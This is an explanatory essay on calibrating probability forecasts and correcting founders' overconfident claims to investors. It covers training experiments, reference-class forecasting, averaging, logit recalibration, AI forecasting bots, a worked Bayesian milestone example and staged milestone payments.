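The simplest way to teach calibration would be to tell people whether they were right, and perhaps to give them a score that penalizes overconfidence. Martin and Mandel (2025) tested both ideas in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, which reports two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two large cities had the larger population and said how confident they were.

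One group got no feedback. A second learned whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, saw its percentage of correct answers. A third group got the same feedback, plus a score for each answer and, after each block, a report on whether it was overconfident or underconfident overall. The score was a version of the logarithmic score, redesigned to be easier to understand. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

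Some people were better calibrated than others from the start. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than the rest.

Learning the outcomes of single forecasts probably doesn't improve calibration because each outcome gives so little information about it. The Good Judgment Project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with past frequency, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.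 A forecaster who learned from that outcome alone would conclude that looking up past frequencies was a mistake.

Scoring each answer separately has a similar weakness. An overconfident person who is usually right scores better than a calibrated person on most questions but worse on average, as with the two financial advisers whom students may have compared one stock at a time.

The feedback that worked grouped many answers, so that people could see how often their 90% answers were right. Grouping can't be the whole explanation, because Martin and Mandel's third group also learned whether it was overconfident in general. One overall figure may not be enough for someone who is far too sure at 90% and about right at 60%. Martin and Mandel note that the successful methods have usually needed long sessions with experienced instructors, but the tournament training took under an hour online, with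 no instructor. It told people what to do next, such as finding the base rate, and that seems the more likely difference, although no trial has compared the two approaches directly.

The tournament gives some evidence that seeing outcomes and scores does little on its own to improve calibration. Forecasters with one, two and three years of experience were about equally well calibrated, although they had seen many outcomes and received regular Brier scores. But most of them had little overconfidence to correct. The finance chiefs who forecast the stock market were overconfident, and they widened their ranges only slightly after each miss.

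### Learning caution from an AI

People might also learn calibration by watching someone express sensible doubt. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, tested this with the 300 novices mentioned earlier, who judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's answer after each. Finally, they took a test without feedback or AI, in which a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

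The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answers in one of three forms. The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone. One group saw its original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it on human judgments. The second group saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, so over 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

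Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. The other two groups, including the one that saw the best-calibrated display, barely changed, even though they had seen 100 true answers and 100 more from a very accurate AI.

The novices began with far too many extreme answers, and training with the cautious AI made them much less overconfident, though they remained somewhat so. In the model that separates overconfidence from a general tilt towards either answer, their α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. If they had no such tilt, cells they rated 95% likely to be cancerous would have been cancerous about 70% of the time before the training and 83% afterwards.

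The cautious group didn't get distinctly better at telling cancer from other cells. All three groups became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, and the cautious group's small gain in discrimination wasn't reliably larger than the others'. To check whether its members had learned which cells were hard to judge, the researchers mathematically undid any uniform shift towards 50% and measured how much information was left in the answers. There was only slightly more than before, and no more than in the other groups. People had picked up the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells called for it.

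Caution alone can improve a score because it changes calibration error without affecting discrimination. Suppose half the cells in a set are cancerous, and a novice sorts them into "probably cancer" and "probably not" and is right about 70% of the cells in each group. The table shows how her score changes if she keeps the same groups and changes only the probabilities she assigns to them.

| Her two answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
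|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

When the forecaster answers 95% or 5%, she scores worse than someone who always says 50%. Moving to 90% and 10% cuts her calibration error by about as much as in the experiment, though she knows nothing more about cells. Her score stops improving at 70% and worsens if she becomes more cautious than that, so a lesson in general caution helps only people who start out overconfident.

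An investor who learned this kind of caution would rank ten startups in the same order as before, but she would make better decisions about price. An investment that returns 1.5 times its cost if it succeeds, and nothing otherwise, needs a 67% chance of success to break even. If she used to give a 95% chance of success to companies that succeed 60% of the time, she would have bought such investments and lost money on average.

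The experiment lasted about an hour, tested people immediately and used one kind of picture, so it doesn't show whether the caution lasts or carries over to other tasks. The benefit also depended on how well the display matched the learner. The preprint cites a 2025 study in which people's confidence drifted towards that of the AI they worked with, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. An AI that is nearly always right has to sound nearly certain to be well calibrated, which makes it a poor example for a beginner to follow. The researchers suggest labelling a display that has been toned down for teaching and keeping the AI's real probabilities available.

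### Whether training would improve investment claims

Nobody seems to have run a trial that trained founders or investors and then checked their forecasts of new technology, or one that scored forecasts made several years ahead. In the closest trials, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had business students forecast football, and the tournament volunteers answered questions that mostly closed within months.

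The long wait for outcomes makes it almost impossible to give the kind of feedback that worked in training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees made 200 scored judgments in one session. A founder who makes ten dated claims a year about events five years away would have no results for the first five years and would need about 25 years to collect 200.

A forecaster could practise on short-term questions and hope that the skill carries over to longer-term ones. It might, because most people are overconfident on many kinds of question, and general caution would help with most of them. But the superforecasters had excellent records on short-term questions and still badly underestimated how far AI would improve over three years.

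Events that share a cause create a further difficulty, which *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) analyzes theoretically. A forecaster who gets no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she thinks the events are independent. If a founder gives ten launches a 60% chance each and all of them depend on one new battery, her record will be 100% or 0%, however reasonable her forecast was. Training her to match that record would teach her the wrong lesson. Lichtenstein, who had run the 1980 training study, and Kadane concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

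Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, which can be checked immediately, as a partial substitute for waiting for slow outcomes. This could teach people to notice when their view is unusual. It would be a poor guide where forecasters share the same mistake, as most did about AI progress, because predicting the consensus well earns a good score whether or not the consensus is right.

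Training would also not change a founder's reasons for exaggerating. If it lowers her private estimate from 35% to 25% and she still claims 90%, her claim is further from her belief than before. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Omnicare*, that could put her in a worse legal position than a founder who sincerely believes his 90% claim.

A founder's private estimate might not stay low after training either. Training reduced overconfidence in the tournament by about 2 points, while people in the Munich experiments gained 4 to 6 points of confidence just from expecting to persuade someone. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a founder who trains for an hour and then pitches every week for a year could easily lose the benefit of the training.

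Investors are better candidates for training, since they lose money when they believe a false claim and usually have no reason to exaggerate to themselves. They also hear enough pitches to build a record. An investor could write down her probability that each founder will meet his next few dated milestones and, after 100 or 200 milestones, compare her numbers with the results. This would be the kind of feedback that has worked, and many of the milestones would fall due within a year. But she would be practicing on prototypes and first customers, and would still have to find out whether the same caution suits a forecast of the market in 2032.

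## Methods that correct a forecast

Training is meant to improve the forecaster, but an investor who already has a founder's forecast can't wait for that. She can ask for the number in a different way or adjust the one she has. Some of these methods work without the founder's cooperation, which is useful because a founder who is raising money has little reason to lower his own estimate.

### A probability for every outcome

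People who give a 90% range seem to overlook extreme values. To make people consider them, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible answers to a question into bands and asked people to give each band a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. They then built a 90% range by starting with the most likely band and adding its neighbours until the total reached 90%. A founder forecasting a launch date, for example, might give 10% to a launch before mid-2028, 55% to the following year, 25% to the year after that, and 10% to a later launch or none at all. The founder's 90% range would cover every date up to mid-2030.

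In one experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. The 90% ranges they gave directly contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, compared with 88% for ranges calculated from bands. The ranges from bands were wider (32 degrees Fahrenheit on average, against 24), but their midpoints were no closer to the actual temperature. In another experiment, 334 people estimated when American presidents had first won election. Using bands raised the share of ranges that contained the correct year from 54% to 77%, still well short of 90%.

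The choice of bands affects the forecast. When Haran and colleagues split the same temperature scale into twenty bands instead of ten, people used more of the bands, but their ranges were still narrower. Leaving out a band does more harm. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac that asked home buyers how much their house would gain in value each year and rejected negative numbers. House prices then fell, at one point by 12% a year. For the same reason, when founders forecast when something will happen, the bands should include "never".

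Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that assigning probabilities to bands of outcomes makes people less confident. People may put a few percent in a band only because it is on the screen, and that alone would widen the calculated range. In ten studies, participants predicted outcomes such as how many points a football team would score. Some then filled in bands, and everyone reported their confidence in the original prediction in the same way. Filling in the bands usually raised confidence, contrary to what Hu and Simmons had expected, apparently because spreading probabilities around a best guess reinforced it. Three of the studies tested extra steps meant to lower confidence, and none worked.

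Both results can be true, because a range can become wider and more accurate while the person who gave it becomes surer of his best guess. An investor who uses this method should therefore treat the filled-in bands as the forecast and ignore how confident the founder says he feels afterward. She should also expect the ranges to depend partly on how she drew the bands.

### Reasons the forecast may be wrong

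In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat and colleagues proposed that people are overconfident because they pay too little attention to evidence against the answer they prefer. They gave 68 people two-choice general knowledge questions, first without special instructions and then with instructions to write down every reason for and against each answer before choosing. Without listing reasons, people were 72.0% confident and 62.9% right. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% confident and 66.9% right, so overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given with at least 90% confidence, so the method helped least with near-certain claims.

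A shorter version of the exercise had less effect. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a single reason. Writing a reason in favour of the answer made no difference, while writing one against it improved calibration. Even then, overconfidence fell only from 7.4 points to 5.2, a drop that could be due to chance. Of the 66 people who had to write a reason against their answer, 11 wrote mostly reasons in favour of it.

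The method has also failed with professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), a study of lawyers' predictions, having some lawyers think of reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve their calibration. Lawyers argue for one side, as founders do, so this result may be a better guide to founders than the quiz.

A premortem is a more vivid version of the same exercise. Team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. This makes it easier to raise a problem that nobody wants to mention. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007, drawing on a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The experiment measured the number of reasons, not the accuracy of forecasts, so it doesn't support the claim, sometimes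 made, that premortems make forecasts 30% more accurate. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that students who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. This doesn't show that their lower confidence was more accurate.

Listing the ways a venture could fail also doesn't determine how far to lower the forecast. A founder who thinks of six could reasonably cut his estimated chance of success from 90% to 80% or to 30%.

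### Starting from similar projects

The results of similar projects provide a numerical starting point for a forecast. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this approach the outside view and distinguished it from the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the plan.

Their example was a team in Israel, which included Kahneman, that was writing a school course on decision making. Every member expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew of many similar teams how they had done. The colleague said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average, although his own forecast had been as optimistic as the others. The team carried on as planned and finished eight years later.

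The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and uses those errors to correct the new forecast. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated corrections for the British government. A rail project had to add 40% to its estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. These corrections raised the basic estimate for a proposed Edinburgh tram line from £255 million to £357 million and £400 million respectively. The planners' own allowance for surprises had raised it to only about £320 million.

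The energy cost forecasts and the Good Judgment Project's training both support starting from past cases. But telling people the base rate and leaving the forecast to them is less effective. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes an experiment in which some people learned, before building their own spreadsheets, how many earlier participants had made mistakes in the same task. This helped only modestly. Someone who hears a base rate can decide that it applies to other people, much as most of the business owners surveyed in 1985 did. An investor avoids this by starting from the base rate herself and making the founder justify each change.

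The founder can still dispute which projects are similar. The founder of a battery company might compare it with all hardware startups, with other battery companies, or with the few whose managers had built a factory before. He will probably prefer the group with the best record, and a critic will prefer the one with the worst. A small group of close matches also provides little evidence. Suppose 35% of a large group met their forecasts, but three of the five closest matches did. One compromise is to count the large group as if it were, say, ten more cases:

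$$\frac{3 + 0.35 \times 10}{5 + 10} = 0.43$$

The choice of ten is a judgment about how much the close matches really differ from the rest. Both sides should agree on that number and on the groups before they look up the success rates.

Experts also dispute what counts as a forecasting error. Peter Love and other critics of Flyvbjerg say he measures cost overruns from the early budget, before engineers have finished the design, so some of the measured overrun comes from changes to the project. Flyvbjerg answers that governments decide to build based on the early budget. Investors are in the same position because they decide based on the pitch.

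The outside view fails when the future stops resembling the past, as happened with AI and solar power.

### Averaging independent forecasts

Several people can each write down a probability before hearing anyone else's and then average the results. The arithmetic guarantees some benefit. If *p̄* is the average of *n* forecasts and *y* is the outcome, then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

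The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus a term that grows with their disagreement. Suppose three partners in a fund put the chance of a product launch at 95%, 60% and 40%, for an average of 65%. If the product launches, the partners' average squared error is 0.174 and the averaged forecast's is 0.1225. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.474 and 0.4225. The averaged forecast can never do worse than the partners do on average, though one partner may beat it. Combining forecasts also helped in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

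Combining forecasts doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to estimate, before any work began, the chance that a model of the same kind would complete each of 100 programming tasks. All three predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Investment partners who have all heard the same pitch may also make the same errors.

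Adding poor forecasters to a team can also make its forecasts worse. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters, where a score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.5 and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but larger teams did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08.

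An average of forecasts can also be too close to 50%. Suppose two investors start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Some forecasting teams therefore move their averages away from 50%. They can use the same formula that corrects an overconfident speaker's forecasts.

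### Recalibrating from a known record

If a speaker has a record, an investor can correct his next forecast for his past errors. The usual formula works on the logarithm of the odds, or logit, where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

$$\text{logit}(q) = a \times \text{logit}(p) + b$$

Here *p* is the speaker's stated probability and *q* is the corrected probability. This formula has the same form as the model that described the novices' errors with blood cells. A value of *a* below 1 pulls extreme forecasts towards 50%, and a negative *b* lowers every forecast.

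If a speaker's record gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0 and he states 95%, his odds are 19 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.94. Half of that is 1.47, which converts back to odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. With these values, the correction takes the square root of the odds. The table compares it with a correction for someone who is also too optimistic.

| Stated probability | Corrected, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0 | Corrected, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 |
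|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 79% |
| 95% | 81% | 62% |
| 80% | 67% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 5% | 19% | 8% |

The formula corrects predictions of failure in the same way. If a critic with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0 gives a technology a 5% chance of success, the corrected figure is 19%.

A statistician finds *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to past forecasts and outcomes with logistic regression, which picks the values that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Machine learning researchers call this Platt scaling. Kaddour and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, which reviewed completed programming work and gave it an average 73% chance of being correct, although 35% of it was correct. The correction reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01.

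That figure makes the method look better than it is. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2 Codex rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recalibration can't raise that 58%, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. If a speaker can't tell successes from failures, the best correction moves all his forecasts close to the base rate, like Ada's 40% for every launch. Values fitted to 100 outcomes will also fit those outcomes better than they fit the next 100.

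Most founders have no long record, and some always state the same probability, so their forecasts can't be used to separate *a* from *b*. The formula also leaves a flat "will" at 100%, because the odds of 100% are infinite. An investor could borrow *a* and *b* from the pooled record of many founders, but this would also lower an honest founder's carefully considered 95% to 81%. A founder who knows that investors take the square root of his odds could say 99.7% to make them believe 95%.

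### A second estimate from a language model

An investor without a panel of forecasters can now ask a language model for a forecast. She should give it a question with a date and a source that will settle it, and leave out the founder's probability. The bots that Metaculus builds for its own tournaments must state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome before they give a number.

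AI systems have quickly caught up with professional forecasters on questions that close within months. The best bots trailed Metaculus's professionals by 20 points in spring 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. Wilson reported the summer 2026 result on 1 December, and that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

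The comparison on ForecastBench is weaker than the one on Metaculus because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares the AI systems with superforecasters' performance at one point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

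Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the systems could see the market's price for these. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price, and most of those with enough settled questions did worse than it. Copying the price would therefore have been a strong strategy, but there is usually no such price for a private company's launch date.

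AI forecasters are cheap enough to use on claims that nobody would hire a team of experts to examine. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. For $8, one AI forecaster processed many sources in five minutes and gave a 7% chance that colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its forecast cited the project's own plan, which put a product on sale five to seven years away at the earliest. Another AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Agreement among the three doesn't show that they are right, especially if they rely on the same base rates.

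An investor's question is also harder than those in the tournaments, because she needs a conditional forecast of whether the product will work if she funds it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, and that the experts he spoke to thought these systems still trailed top superforecasters. AI forecasters are also too cautious about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they and the best human forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it has since done so.

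A model becomes much less reliable when it forecasts its own success. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance that its finished work was correct, but only 22% of it was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61%, but only 27% was correct. Like the quiz participants, the models improved when they had to look for problems. Telling them to find bugs before giving a number reduced Claude's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad work, so it had only become more cautious. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for bad work, though that difference could be chance.

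The models also tended to judge a task slightly more accurately before anyone had attempted it than after seeing a plausible result, though this difference, too, could have been due to chance. An investor could copy this by asking a model how hard the founder's problem is before showing it the pitch.

Newer models have the same weakness. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than always saying 50%. Because the model chose the problems itself, it probably picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated, as founders do when they choose among ideas.

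Its ranking was still useful. It solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest. The same may be true of founders, so an investor could learn something from which milestones a founder rates as most likely, even if every estimate is too high.

### One claim, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a founder tells an investor that his company "will" reach $50 million in revenue in 2029. When she asks for a probability, he says 95%.

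Companies that merged with SPACs met 35% of their checkable revenue forecasts, and she uses that as the base rate. It is only a starting point, because his company is private and might belong in a different group. A 35% probability gives odds of 35 to 65, or about 0.54 to 1.

Evidence changes the odds according to how much more common it is among companies that succeed than among those that fail:

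$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the company succeeds})}{P(\text{evidence, if it fails})}$$

If every founder sounds certain, the fraction is 1 and his 95% forecast leaves her estimate at 35%. If instead 90% of founders who succeed sound certain, and 80% of those who fail do, his certainty raises her estimate only to 38%.

Next, she looks for evidence that failing companies find harder to produce. The company had promised a working prototype by June, and an engineer whom she hired confirms that it passed the agreed test on time. She estimates that 80% of the companies that eventually meet their revenue forecasts reach such a milestone, and 40% of those that don't. Among 100 companies, she would expect this:

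| | Reached the milestone | Missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later met the revenue forecast | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Did not | 26 | 39 | 65 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Of the 54 companies that reached the milestone, 28 met their forecast, so her estimate rises to about 52%. If the company had missed the milestone, her estimate would have fallen to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If she had started from 20%, the same milestone would have raised her estimate to only 33%. A second milestone, also twice as likely among the successes, would raise 52% to 68%, but only if it tests something new. Passing the same test again in a different building would add very little. A verified prototype is also better evidence about the engineering than about whether customers will pay.

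### Payment by milestones

The founder still puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 95%, and the investor can't prove him wrong. They can make a deal anyway if part of the money depends on reaching it.

Suppose the investor and the company meet before the prototype test. The company needs $10 million, and her share will be worth $25 million if it meets its forecast and nothing if it doesn't. With a 35% chance of meeting the forecast, she expects $8.75 million back, so she won't pay $10 million now. But the prototype needs only $2 million, and the other $8 million is for a factory. She offers $2 million now and $8 million if the prototype passes.

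By her estimate, the prototype has a 54% chance of passing. If it passes, she pays another $8 million, and her stake is worth 52% of $25 million, or about $13 million. If it fails, her stake is worth only $3.8 million, so she stops. Over 100 such deals, she would pay an average of $6.3 million per deal and get back $7 million. Paying in stages therefore earns her a small profit on an investment that would lose money if she paid the full amount at once.

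If the founder is 95% sure of success and accepts her figures for the milestone, he expects the prototype to pass 78% of the time, so he expects to give up less by accepting the condition than she thinks he will. They need to agree on what counts as passing the test and who will judge it, but not on whether the true chance of success is 95% or 35%.

The founder's response to the condition also gives her some information. If he claims 95% but won't let any of the money depend on a test he says he will pass, he may be less sure than he sounds, or he may worry that she will use a short delay to renegotiate. A founder with a 10% chance would still pass this test 44% of the time, so accepting the terms doesn't prove much. A test that few failing companies could pass would distinguish between founders better.

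Milestone payments can distort the work. A founder who needs to pass a test in June may build a prototype that can pass it and do little else, or put off the hardest problem until after the payment. The test therefore has to cover the part of the project most likely to fail. The investor also has to keep enough money for later payments, because a company that passes every test can still collapse without them.

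NASA used such payments in 2006, when it agreed to help two companies develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. One of them, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private money that its agreement required, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. NASA paid the other, SpaceX, as it completed each step, and SpaceX reached the station in 2012, about three years later than planned.
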